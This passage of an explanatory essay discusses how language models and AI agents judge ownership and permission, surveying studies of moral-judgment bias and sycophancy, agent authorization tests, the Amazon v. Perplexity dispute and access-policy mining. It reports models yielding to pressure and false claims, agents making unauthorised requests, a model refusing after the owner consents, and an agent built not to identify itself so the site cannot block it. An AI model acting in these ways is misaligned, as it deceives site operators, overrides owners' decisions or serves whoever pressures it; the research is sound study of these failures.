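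The study tested biases about action and wording rather than ownership. Dolan's examples of its dilemmas include assisted suicide and whistle-blowing. 404 Media reports that the everyday dilemmas came from categories such as "roommate" and "family dog", so some may involve belongings. The last part of the study compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly and the version without chatbot fine-tuning did not, so the training that turns a model into an assistant may have introduced them.

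Those models date from 2024, but newer ones have similar problems. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. A model may answer "yes" because it agrees, because it is biased towards the word, or because "yes" comes first among the options. Huang varied these separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias towards "no" of 0.91, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Of that 0.91, the word accounted for 0.70 and the order of the options for 0.21.

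GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, tended to affirm whatever statement it was asked about, with a bias of 0.42 when the answers were neutral letters. Such a model would tend to agree both that throwing away the mug is acceptable and that it is wrong. Huang's simpler check, which compared each question with its reverse, showed a bias of only 0.08, presumably because a bias against the word "yes" offset the tendency to affirm.

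Researchers can cancel some of these effects by averaging a model's answers to a question and its reverse. If the model allows the robot to throw away the mug in 20% of trials with one question and 60% with the reverse, its underlying stance is roughly 40%. This helps researchers measure a model, but it doesn't help the robot respond to Ben, who will word his request only one way. Huang's dilemmas concern sacrificing people, failing to act, redistribution and assisted dying. Redistribution comes closest to property, but the set was not designed to test ownership.

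Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold.

### Who tells the story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge who was at fault in 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum, before and after small edits. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. Rerunning the models on the same posts without edits altered about as many (8.3%), so the trivial edits had no clear effect.

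Retelling the post from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. A third-person version changed 27.3%, and a first-person version without the forum's usual language changed 21.3%. Since the narrator still says "I" in the first-person version, the switch from "I" to "the main person" probably explains only a small part of the effect. The models may have judged differently once nothing told them that the text came from a forum where strangers hand out blame. (Changes to the instructions had effects of similar size.)

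Verdicts were more stable in clear cases. Verdicts that the other person was at fault changed 8.9% of the time, while verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time. If property disputes follow this pattern, a model's judgment about a mug on Ann's own desk should be steadier than its judgment about a tent that she bought and shared with Ben. But the main results are not broken down by topic, so they don't show how often verdicts changed in disputes over belongings.

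A model might also side with a narrator just because the narrator is the one telling the story. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) compared first-person and third-person prompts about ambiguous social situations. Models sided with the narrator's account in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones. With so few prompts, a gap this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

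Defending oneself can make a model's verdict harsher. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line of self-defense to narrators' accounts, verdicts against the narrators rose by 1.9 percentage points. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. When the researchers replaced his question about whether he was to blame with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. The facts of the quarrel were the same, so the models were probably not responding to better evidence.

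### Arguments and group pressure

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to rate 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, then gave them an argument for a different rating. When that rating was one or two points from a model's own, the models moved 30–50% of the way toward it. When it was at least four points away, they moved only 7–24% of the way. Differences in the arguments' persuasiveness explained little of this.

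Resisting conclusions far from its own view can help or hurt a model's judgments about property. A model firmly opposed to touching Ann's mug might resist Ben's plea that she won't mind, but it might also resist a good argument for moving the mug away from a fire. The distance between the model's view and a conclusion does not indicate how good the argument is. Wang and Koch presented one argument at a time, so it remains unclear whether several arguments for small changes would move a model further than one argument for a large change.

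The researchers also took a rating that a model had not favoured and told the model it was its own earlier answer. GPT-4o adopted the rating in 91% of trials when told it was its own, 44% when told it was the user's and 17% when told it was another AI's. Five newer models adopted the rating in only 12–42% of trials when told it was their own. A false report of a model's earlier answer gives it no reason to think that answer is right, so any shift towards it counts as instability.

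When a second prompt argued for the models' original view, seven of the eight models kept between 26% and 47% of the ratings they had adopted. Wang and Koch compare this to people defending a position because they have committed to it. But the second prompt also repeated the planted rating, so the models may just have been weighing two cues in the same text.

In the last study, the experimenters assigned positions to three copies of a model and gave the model their arguments. The more capable models mostly kept their original rating when the copies were two to one against it. When all three opposed it, the probability these models gave their original rating fell below one half in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the two weaker models. Since the experimenters chose the positions, the number of copies on each side was no evidence of which side was right. Similarly, a robot does not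 have Ann's permission just because three colleagues assure it that she won't mind. This matters because the models that Xiao and colleagues tested already responded more than people did to public recognition of someone as an owner.

Wang and Koch's dilemmas cover topics such as resource allocation, punishment and privacy, but property is not a separate category. They cite *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) as evidence that long exchanges shift models' beliefs. In that paper's persuasion experiment, one agent tries over several turns to change another's answer to a moral problem. In some versions the persuading agent can use only relevant information, and in others only appeals to values. A property test could use the same division. A persuader could give information about the mug, such as "The mug is cracked", or appeal to the value of a tidy office, which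 is not evidence of what Ann wants.

*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) uses two scenarios from the collection by Jin and colleagues, which includes property cases such as Hank and his neighbour's windows. The two scenarios probably concern one of the collection's other two rules. The shares of people who found the acts permissible, 0.3488 and 0.6977, match 15 and 30 people out of 43, but 60 people judged each property case.

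### What a bare claim is worth

Suppose the mug has one owner, and the robot gives Ben a prior probability of 0.2 of being that person. In this situation, 90% of owners would say "it's mine", and so would 10% of other people. (All the numbers in this example are made up.) After Ben makes the claim, Bayes' rule gives

P(Ben owns it | claim) = 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

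Now suppose that whoever claims the mug gets to keep it, and that 80% of non-owners would therefore claim it too. The posterior is then

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22

Ben says the same words in both cases. In the first, an owner is nine times as likely as anyone else to say them, so the claim multiplies the odds that he owns the mug by 9. In the second, it multiplies them by only 1.125, so the robot learns almost nothing from it.

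Repeating the claim adds little in either case, because someone who has made a false claim once will usually make it again when asked. A robot that treated a second "it's mine" as independent evidence would wrongly raise the probability from 0.69 to 0.95.

Even a 0.69 probability that Ben owns the mug is too low to justify throwing it away. The probability that someone else owns it would have to fall below the earlier threshold of about 0.05. With a prior of 0.2 for Ben, his claim would have to multiply the odds that he is the owner by 80, so no more than about one non-owner in 90 could make such a claim. Baxter treated a newcomer's claim as if it were at least that reliable, although someone else had already claimed the object.

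When Ben says "Ann said I could", he concedes that the mug is Ann's, but the robot still doesn't know whether she gave permission or for what. It can usually check by asking her. "Ann won't mind" is a weaker claim, because Ben is only predicting what she would say.

Computer systems can avoid much of this guesswork by ignoring unverified claims. *ResidualAuth* (2026) tests language agents in a simulated shared workspace where people's permissions change over time. An announcement that someone has gained or lost a permission counts only if it arrives on an authenticated channel. In the calculation, the channel makes false announcements so rare that a single message can settle the question. A message from Ann's own account could settle the question about her mug in the same way.

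### How models weigh their sources

Language models give some claims more weight than others. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that four GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt gave the claim's source a better record of accuracy. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

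An unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. In a dispute over a mug, the third party's claim should often count for more, since a bystander who says "it's Ben's" has less to gain than Ben does. The effect was about the same whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, so it probably does not depend on the user's approval.

These were factual questions, not property cases. A model can reject a false claim about chemistry because it learned some chemistry in training, but it did not learn in training who owns the mug on the desk. To judge ownership, it has to rely more on what people say, so their motives matter more.

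Telling the model about those motives may not be enough. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) examines agents that choose among options using claims from competing publishers. When the system labelled a claim as a competitor's opinion, the agent repeated the label but still reasoned from the claim. Even the strongest labelling let 4.2% of the attack through, and it interfered with legitimate use more than removing such claims did. Instead of labelling Ben's claim, a robot could keep it out of its ownership record until Ann had a chance to answer.

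*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) found no difference in unauthorised requests when authority was claimed. However, agents made these requests in all 60 trials even without such a claim, so the test could not have shown an increase.

### When a changed verdict is good reasoning

A property test could keep one story fixed and change only what Ben says. In this example, Ann owns the mug, and the model has judged that the robot may not throw it away.

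| Change | What should happen to the verdict |
|---|---|
| Ben asks whether the robot must keep the mug, instead of whether it may bin it | It stays the same |
| He repeats the request a third time | It stays the same |
| He says the mug is cracked | Binning becomes more reasonable, but Ann should still decide |
| He says the mug is his | It shifts according to how likely a false claim is |
| Ann confirms from her own account that he may bin it | It reverses |

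Researchers would first need to measure how often the verdict changes without any disagreement. They could also follow *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026), where a model gives an answer in one turn and faces disagreement in the next. This separates a reversal from initial uncertainty. Control conversations should repeat the question in the second turn without disagreeing. Researchers could also replace "the mug is cracked" with "I really want it gone". If both remarks shift the verdict equally, the model is probably responding to pressure rather than to the reason.

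When a model responds to a claim, researchers can compare its revised belief with its own assumptions. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the prior probability of a hypothesis, the likelihood of some evidence if the hypothesis were true or false, and the posterior probability, then checked whether the answers fitted Bayes' rule. They also compared answers when the prompt contained no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's. If a model gave a prior of 0.2 and likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 for Ben's claim, Bayes' rule would give a posterior of about 0.69, so an answer of 0.95 would give the claim too much weight.

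Replacing the third party's opinion with the user's raised the log-odds of the favoured outcome by 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.163 for the small model Llama 3.2 1B. These shifts would raise a 50% probability to about 52% and 76%. The tasks included moral judgments, but none specifically about property.

Testing whether a model is consistent with Bayes' rule is useful because it doesn't require agreement on the right verdict. But a model could be consistent and still assume that people almost never lie about owning things. Atwell and colleagues also found that deference sometimes reduced errors, because some models had revised their beliefs too little and deference moved them in the right direction. A test therefore needs to check the model's assumptions as well as its final belief.

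A test of deference also has to include claims that the model should accept. In a comparison where half of the suggested answers were correct, Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the source was described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much better in a test of deference alone, but it distinguished less between users and trustworthy sources. Instructions meant to reduce deference to users also made models less willing to accept corrections from trustworthy sources.

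If these rates carried over to property, a robot running on Sonnet 5 would often give Ann's mug to whoever asked for it, while one running on Opus 5 might keep refusing after Ann had agreed. Such a refusal is less serious when Ann wants the mug thrown away, because she can still do it herself. If she has asked the robot to rescue the mug from a leaking ceiling, the mug could be damaged because the robot refused.

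## From physical objects to files, accounts, data and ideas

If Ben takes Ann's mug, she can't use it, because it can be in only one place. But he can copy her draft report to his laptop while she goes on editing the original, and she may never notice. The Theft Act's definition doesn't seem to fit this, because someone who takes only a copy doesn't intend to deprive the owner of anything permanently. Ann may still object, since Ben can now read, change or pass on what she wrote.

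### Which cues survive copying

A system that learned about ownership from mugs would have to check each cue before relying on it here. First possession, for example, could make either Ben or Ann the owner. Ben's copy was created on his laptop, so he was the first to have that file, and the computer will probably list him as its owner. But Ann had the text first.

Recent use is an even weaker cue than it was for Tan and colleagues' robot. Ten people can open a draft in one afternoon, and the last change may come from a spelling checker. Location is ambiguous because the draft may be in a folder that Ben set up, in an account their employer pays for, on a machine a storage company owns. Each place has someone in charge of it, but none of them wrote the draft. A folder can still be a useful hint, as a desk is, because a document in Ann's private folder is probably her work.

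Making a thing and controlling who may use it carry over better to files. A draft has an author, and its sharing settings record who may open it. But an IT administrator can usually change those settings without having a claim to the text.

Giving someone a file also differs from giving them an object. When Ann gives Ben a mug, a five-year-old knows that it is now his. If she emails him a photograph, they both have it, so the record of who owns it may not need to change. Ben has gained a copy and some permission to use it, but whether he may post it online depends on what Ann meant to allow.

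### A colleague's draft in a shared folder

In this invented example, Ann has drafted a report on late deliveries that includes a table of 40 customers with their addresses and complaints. She keeps it in a folder that Ben set up in their employer's storage account. The software lets Ben and Carla open, change and delete anything in the folder. The answers below are plausible for an ordinary office, though contracts and local law could change them.

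| | Read | Edit | Delete | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who wrote it | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the employer needs it | If the employer agrees, without the customer data |
| Ben and Carla, who share the folder | Yes | If Ann wants changes | No | No |
| The employer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Without the customer data |
| The storage company | No | No | No | No |
| A customer in the report | Her own entry | She can ask for corrections | She can ask for her entry to go | No |

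Nobody has all the rights over the draft that Ann has over her mug. The storage company owns the machine that holds the draft but has no say over the text. A household robot's record could list Ann and her employer as joint owners, but it would have no place for a customer who has a say over one line of the file.

The software lets Ben delete the draft, although he doesn't have permission. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction in its tests of AI agents, where being able to delete a file doesn't count as permission to delete it.

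Permission for one act also doesn't imply permission for another. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that access to a document need not include authority to send it elsewhere. Their example is an assistant that has to turn records into a report and can process them locally or through an outside service. Suppose Carla asks such an assistant to summarise Ann's draft. Both methods might produce the same summary, but the outside service would also receive 40 customers' addresses.

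Zhou and Zhang also separate information from authority. The assistant can find the right recipient in a company directory, but the listing doesn't authorize it to send that person more than the user allowed. The words "free to share" in the draft are permission only if whoever wrote them was entitled to give it.

Withdrawing permission is harder for a file than for a mug. When Ann takes back her mug, Ben no longer has it. But if she removes Carla's access to the draft, the assistant may still have a saved copy. The assistant would have to delete that copy, and Ann has no easy way to check that it did.

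The dangerous act changes too. Throwing the mug away was the mistake that a robot could not undo. For a file it is usually publishing, since many storage services keep deleted files for a while. Let p be the probability that somebody entitled to object would do so. With made-up penalties, suppose that wrongly deleting a recoverable file is twice as bad as leaving clutter in the folder, and that wrongly publishing it is 200 times as bad as wrongly holding it back. The agent should then delete only if

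2 × p < 1 − p, so p < 1/3

and publish only if

200 × p < 1 − p, so p < 1/201, or about 0.005

An agent that kept the mug's penalty of 20 for both acts would hesitate too much over deleting and far too little over publishing.

Publishing is harder still when many people must consent. Suppose each of the 40 customers has a 0.95 probability of agreeing, independently of the others. The probability that they all agree is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13, so the agent couldn't count on everyone's consent even though almost every customer would give it. It would do better to remove the customer data than to write to 40 people.

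### Children on ideas, files and personal data

Children begin to treat intangible things as property somewhat later than they do toys. In *Children Apply Principles of Physical Ownership to Ideas*, Shaw, Li and Olson (2012) asked whether people apply ownership to ideas only because they have learned about copyright. Children aged six to eight decided who owned an idea much as they decided who owned an object, favouring whoever had it first and, in another study, whoever could restrict other people's access to it.

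A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, notes that children almost never invent patented technologies and rarely appear in copyright disputes. They therefore probably didn't learn these rules from the law. But they may have learned them at school, where teachers tell them not to copy, so the result doesn't show that the rules are innate.

*Data ownership judgments in childhood* (Nancekivell, Vanstone and Nishikiori, 2026) tested who children think owns personal data. Ninety children aged five to ten heard about Sally, who tells a computer game that she lives in a house on Kirk Street, and also that houses have kitchens. After each statement, the experimenter said the game now had that information and asked whether the information belonged to Sally, the game or no one. Children older than seven and a half named Sally more often for the personal facts than for the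 general ones. Younger children didn't reliably distinguish the two.

In a second study, 128 children aged five to twelve said who should be "in charge" of the information, meaning who decides who may hear and use it. Children aged eight and over chose Sally more often for the personal facts, while those aged five to seven again made no clear distinction.

Nancekivell and colleagues take the similar timing as support for the naive theory of ownership described earlier, since children seem to start giving the owner control at about the same age as they start seeing data as owned. But the two studies tested different children and divided the age groups at different points, so a gap of several months could easily go undetected.

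In the first study, the younger children often named Sally as the owner. Nancekivell and colleagues suggest that they may have been using first possession, since Sally had each piece of information before the game did. Under this rule, Sally correctly owns her address, but she also owns the fact that houses have kitchens. A machine would make the same mistake if it treated everything a user typed as that user's property.

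Nancekivell and colleagues cite work by Lee and Gelman (2022) in which nine-year-olds reasoned much as adults do about owners' rights over digital files. Children and adults differ more about tracking. Five-year-olds know that digitally tracking someone else's location is less acceptable than tracking their own, but unlike adults, children find tracking other people generally acceptable. A child, or a machine that learned from children, would therefore be a poor adviser to an adult who stores location data on colleagues.

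Ideas also come with a norm of giving credit, which hardly applies to mugs. People judge someone who uses another person's idea differently depending on whether he credits that person. Ben can sometimes make up for using Ann's idea by telling everybody that it is hers, but that wouldn't make up for drinking from her mug.

### Facts, wording and authorship

European law draws a line similar to the older children's, leaving general facts unowned. In November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the EU's Court of Justice a non-binding opinion on a Hungarian publisher's complaint that Google's Gemini had reproduced its articles. According to dpa-AFX's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he thinks chatbots can infringe press publishers' rights, but that those rights protect an article's specific wording, not the facts it reports. The decisive point is whether an answer recognisably reuses the article's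 form of expression, so that readers no longer have a reason to open the original. It also matters whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall.

An agent has to make similar judgments when someone asks it to reuse Ann's draft. The COAT disputes are only indirect evidence of how language models would judge authorship. A sword or a gold necklace can go to only one claimant, and even a phone number, which is intangible, normally has one user at a time. None of these cases requires a model to separate an author's wording from the facts it conveys.

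A test could ask a model to do three things with the draft: mention its main finding in an email, quote a paragraph and credit Ann, and paste two pages into a report under Ben's name. A model that had learned only "don't use other people's things" would reject all three requests, while one that checked only whether Ann had lost the file would accept them all. Most colleagues would presumably accept the email if the finding isn't confidential, want to know who will read the quotation, and object to the pasted pages.

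### Entering a computer and misusing what is inside

A person has to access a file before they can copy it, and American law treats that access a little like entering a building. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization or goes beyond the access they have.

The Supreme Court narrowed the second part in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from an area that is off limits to them, such as a restricted file or folder, but not by using permitted information for an improper purpose. If Carla opens Ann's draft to find out where a neighbour lives, she misuses the customer data, but under this reading she doesn't exceed her access.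 She probably does exceed it if she breaks into a folder that only the personnel department may open.

The narrow reading makes sense for a criminal law, because the Court was worried about punishing people for everyday computer use. But it would be a bad definition of permission for an agent, because the agent could then do anything with any file it could open.

Owners can still be protected by their user agreements when the CFAA doesn't apply. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose area includes California, held that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorization. But according to Ropes & Gray, a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with a judgment for LinkedIn, $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

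### When the customer agrees and the platform objects

An online shopping account contains a customer's orders and payment details, but it runs on the shop's computers. The customer may want an AI agent to use the account while the shop wants to keep the agent out.

The Ninth Circuit had sided with the platform in an earlier dispute of this kind, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had voluntarily shared their login details with that company, and that the company's continued access after Facebook told it to stop was unauthorized.

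*Amazon v. Perplexity* tests whether this reasoning applies to AI agents. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's own browser then communicates with Amazon. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Identifying the assistant to the site would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to have the browser do so.

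Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. A district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order in August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the August decision as the first federal appeals ruling on whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

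The court reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026), so it was the customer who accessed Amazon, with the tool's help. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued for this reading and calls it legally and technically right. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that the court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. The court feared that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary customers into criminals for using such an agent.

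The court decided that the only visitor was the customer, whom Amazon had already let in, not that a customer's consent outweighs a platform's objection. Ropes & Gray warn that the result could differ for an agent that contacts the site from its developer's servers or acts with less direction from the user. The court also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

If the customer is the one who enters, she may be the one who is liable. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now sue users instead. He thinks it would be bad if people had to research whether they may visit each site they use. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon's wishes, since Amazon had stated them clearly. He expects no easy answer, because site operators need the power to keep attackers out but will claim more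 of it than they should.

In September the Ninth Circuit again refused Amazon's request to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law and in which it accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's employees had done, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the judge had removed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

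Amazon has also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin reports that Amazon compares such agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at the launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

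Amazon's comparison is fair in one respect. A customer can let an agent see her own orders, but she can't give it rights over Amazon's servers, just as having a coat in Ann's office doesn't entitle Carla to lend the office out. But Amazon has already admitted the customer, and shops don't usually control which aids, such as glasses, their customers use. Amazon's motives may also be partly commercial. Perplexity has said that Amazon wants to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

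Identifying itself seems the better default for an agent that is meant to respect boundaries, because an owner's right to exclude is of little use if the owner can't tell who is visiting. The drawback is that some sites will turn agents away for bad reasons, and their customers will have to shop there themselves or use another site.

### One concept or several

People may apply a single concept of ownership to all these cases, or they may use several sets of rules that are all called "ownership". The best evidence for a single concept is that children use first possession and control of permission to decide who owns an idea, at an age when few of them can know any copyright law. If there is a single concept, a machine that understood ownership of mugs well would have less to learn about ownership of files.

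The case for several sets of rules is that the law protects different interests in different ways. The CFAA concerns who accessed a computer, contract law concerns what the parties agreed to, and copyright law concerns whose wording someone reused. All three questions apply to Ann's draft, and the customers have a separate interest in their addresses.

Privacy could explain the children's answers about Sally without any concept of property. A child may think that Sally should decide who hears her address because strangers could misuse it. Nancekivell and colleagues ask more generally whether ownership rights are specific to ownership or reflect broader moral principles. Researchers could ask children whether Sally can sell her address to the game and lose her say over it. She can do that with a mug, so a child who said she couldn't do it with her address would probably be thinking of something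 other than ordinary property.

The psychological theories don't settle the matter. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ownership* mentions territorial behaviour in animals as a possible origin of people's ideas about ownership, besides the bodily rights and general-purpose mental systems discussed earlier. A territorial origin would fit accounts and servers, which people talk about entering, and a bodily origin would fit personal data, but neither fits the ownership of ideas very well.

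In each case, somebody is entitled to decide and others need that person's consent. A machine could learn this from mugs and apply it to files. It would have to learn separately who decides about each act and each part of a file, perhaps with help from an office's records of past access. For example, it would need to know that Ann can approve a change to the wording of her draft but can't consent on a customer's behalf to publishing their address.

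## Access rules learned from logs of past use

An office's computers usually record who opened, changed or deleted each file. Security engineers have long tried to turn such records into rules about who may do what, a process they call policy mining. The robot that Tan and colleagues built learned mostly from people's objections to what it did, but a policy miner usually has to learn from behaviour alone. Some of that behaviour may have drawn no objections because nobody knew about it.

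### Roles and attributes

An access control policy determines who may do what to which files. Under role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator groups permissions into roles, such as "report editor", and assigns the roles to people. Ben may delete a report if one of his roles includes that permission. Under attribute-based access control (ABAC), a rule compares facts about the person with facts about the file, as in "staff may read the files of their own department". If Carla moves from sales to personnel, she gains access to the personnel files and loses access to the sales files as soon as someone updates her department. *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) gives an example of a rule that roles alone can't express: database backups are allowed only at certain hours and from certain network addresses.

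*Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (Cotrini Jimenez, 2019) illustrates role-based and attribute-based policies with three users and three permissions, each belonging to either a trading or a technology department. Users should have exactly the permissions of their own department, which a policy can express with two roles or one attribute rule. But the organisation's actual permission table mistakenly gives Bob a permission from the other department and leaves out one that Charlie should have from his own. Charlie will probably complain when he can't do his job, but Bob has no reason to mention his extra permission, so excess permissions tend to go uncorrected for longer than missing ones.

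Role mining takes a table of this kind and searches for roles that reproduce it. Suppose Ann can read and edit reports, Carla can read the payroll, and Ben can do all three. Two roles are enough, one for reports and one for the payroll, with Ben holding both. In 2007 Vaidya, Atluri and Guo defined the role mining problem as finding the smallest set of roles that reproduces the table exactly. They proved that deciding whether a given number of roles is enough is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large table. Any combination of permissions could be a role, and 30 permissions allow more than a billion combinations. Practical programs therefore look for a good set of roles that may not be the smallest.

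Even a perfect solution would reproduce the mistakes in the table. If Ben accidentally kept his payroll access when he changed jobs, the smallest set of roles that matches the table still gives him that access.

### From log entries to rules

Some organisations have no such table, for instance because their permissions exist only in a program's code. Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, instead mined attribute rules from records of what people had done, and believed that theirs was the first algorithm to do so. It works roughly as follows:

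1. It picks a log entry, such as Carla reading a sales file, and writes a rule from Carla's attributes and the file's.
2. It tries to make the rule more general. "Sales staff may read sales files" can become "staff may read the files of their own department".
3. It repeats this until the rules cover every entry in the log, then merges and simplifies them.
4. It keeps the rules with the best scores.

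A log contains only the permissions that people used, so Xu and Stoller treat it as a lower bound on the permissions they had. The mined rules may therefore grant requests that are missing from the log, which are over-assignments. They may also leave out requests that are in the log, which are under-assignments, in case some of those uses should never have happened. The score adds both to the length of the policy, and a lower score is better:

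score = length + w₁ × (over-assignments / number of users) + w₂ × (share of log entries left out)

Suppose five people who all work in sales share a folder of eight sales files. That makes 40 possible requests to read a file, and 12 of them appear in the log. A policy with 12 separate rules, each naming one person, one file and one act, has a length of 36 and grants nothing extra, so its score is 36. The rule "staff may read the files of their own department" has a length of 2 but grants 28 more requests, so its score is 2 + w₁ × 28/5. The general rule has the lower score if w₁ is below about 6. The administrator has to choose w₁ by deciding how much excess is acceptable, because it can't be worked out from the log.

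With the second weight, w₂, leaving out a rare use adds little to the score. Omitting an act that accounts for one log entry in 10,000 adds only 0.0001 × w₂, while keeping it may take an extra rule. The algorithm is right to drop the act if the entry came from a snooping colleague, but the entry could equally have come from the yearly audit.

Xu and Stoller tested the algorithm on hand-written and synthetic policies and found it effective even when the log reflected only a fraction of the permissions.

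### Rhapsody and the hidden gap

The general rule covers 40 requests, 12 of which are in the log, so its confidence is 12/40, or 0.30. This is an average, so it can combine groups of files with very different rates of use. Suppose six of the eight files are orders, two are complaints about members of staff, and nobody has opened a complaint. The rule's confidence is then 12/30, or 0.40, for orders and 0/10, or 0, for complaints. The rule may therefore grant too much access, which cannot be seen from its overall confidence.

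Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin (2018), in *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs*, designed a measure called reliability to catch such cases. It is the lowest confidence found among the rule and its narrower versions, leaving aside versions that cover very few requests. Their algorithm, Rhapsody, uses it in three stages:

1. It finds the rules that match a significant number of log entries.
2. It calculates each rule's reliability and discards those below a threshold.
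3. It removes any rule for which a shorter one does the same job.

In the example, Rhapsody rejects the general rule because its reliability is 0. It can keep "staff may read their department's orders" if there is no similar gap among the orders. Cotrini Jimenez says that Rhapsody, unlike earlier attribute miners, is guaranteed to find all the rules that pass these three tests and no others.

An empty group may still be a coincidence. If each request had a 30% chance of appearing in the log, independently of the rest, a particular group of ten would be empty about 3% of the time, so a miner that examines many groups will find some that are empty by chance. A gap that isn't due to chance is still ambiguous, because staff may have left the complaints unread either because they had no permission to read them or because nobody needed to answer one that month.

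According to Sanders and Yue, Rhapsody cannot handle 20 or more attributes, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of rules that a request may satisfy. It also gives administrators no way to weigh excess permissions against missing ones. Cotrini Jimenez later developed Unicorn, a general method for building policy miners, and reports that an attribute miner built with it outperformed Rhapsody.

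### Least privilege as a prediction

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. Sanders and Yue treat it as a prediction problem, in which the best policy grants what people are about to use and nothing else. They worked with 4.7 million events from the audit logs of Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing platform, and more than 1,700 attributes.

The method first searches the log from an observation period for combinations of attribute values that often occur together, such as "developer, read, test database". It turns these into candidate rules, scores them and assembles a policy. Sanders and Yue then test the policy on the operation period that immediately follows. They keep the events in order because people change jobs, and a random split of the log would let the method learn from events that happened after the ones it is tested on.

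A policy's true positive rate is the share it grants of the privileges people tried to use, so it falls when the policy is too strict. Its false positive rate is the share it grants of all unused privileges, so it rises when the policy is too generous. The mined attribute policies had a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate than a role-based method, even when they learned from less data.

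A policy can have a low false positive rate and still grant many privileges that nobody uses. Suppose a system has a million possible privileges and the policy grants 200. People use 90 of those and attempt to use 10 others that the policy denies. The true positive rate is 0.90 and the false positive rate is 110/999,900, or about 0.0001, yet more than half of the grants went unused. Sanders and Yue use this false positive rate because the number of possible privileges far exceeds the number of log entries. It is suitable for comparing two policies on the same system, but it is a poor measure of how much access an intruder with a stolen password would get.

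Their definition of excess is also debatable because it counts any privilege that goes unused in the operation period as an error. Permission to lock every account after a break-in may go unused for years, but someone in the office still needs to have it.

### What people did and what they had permission to do

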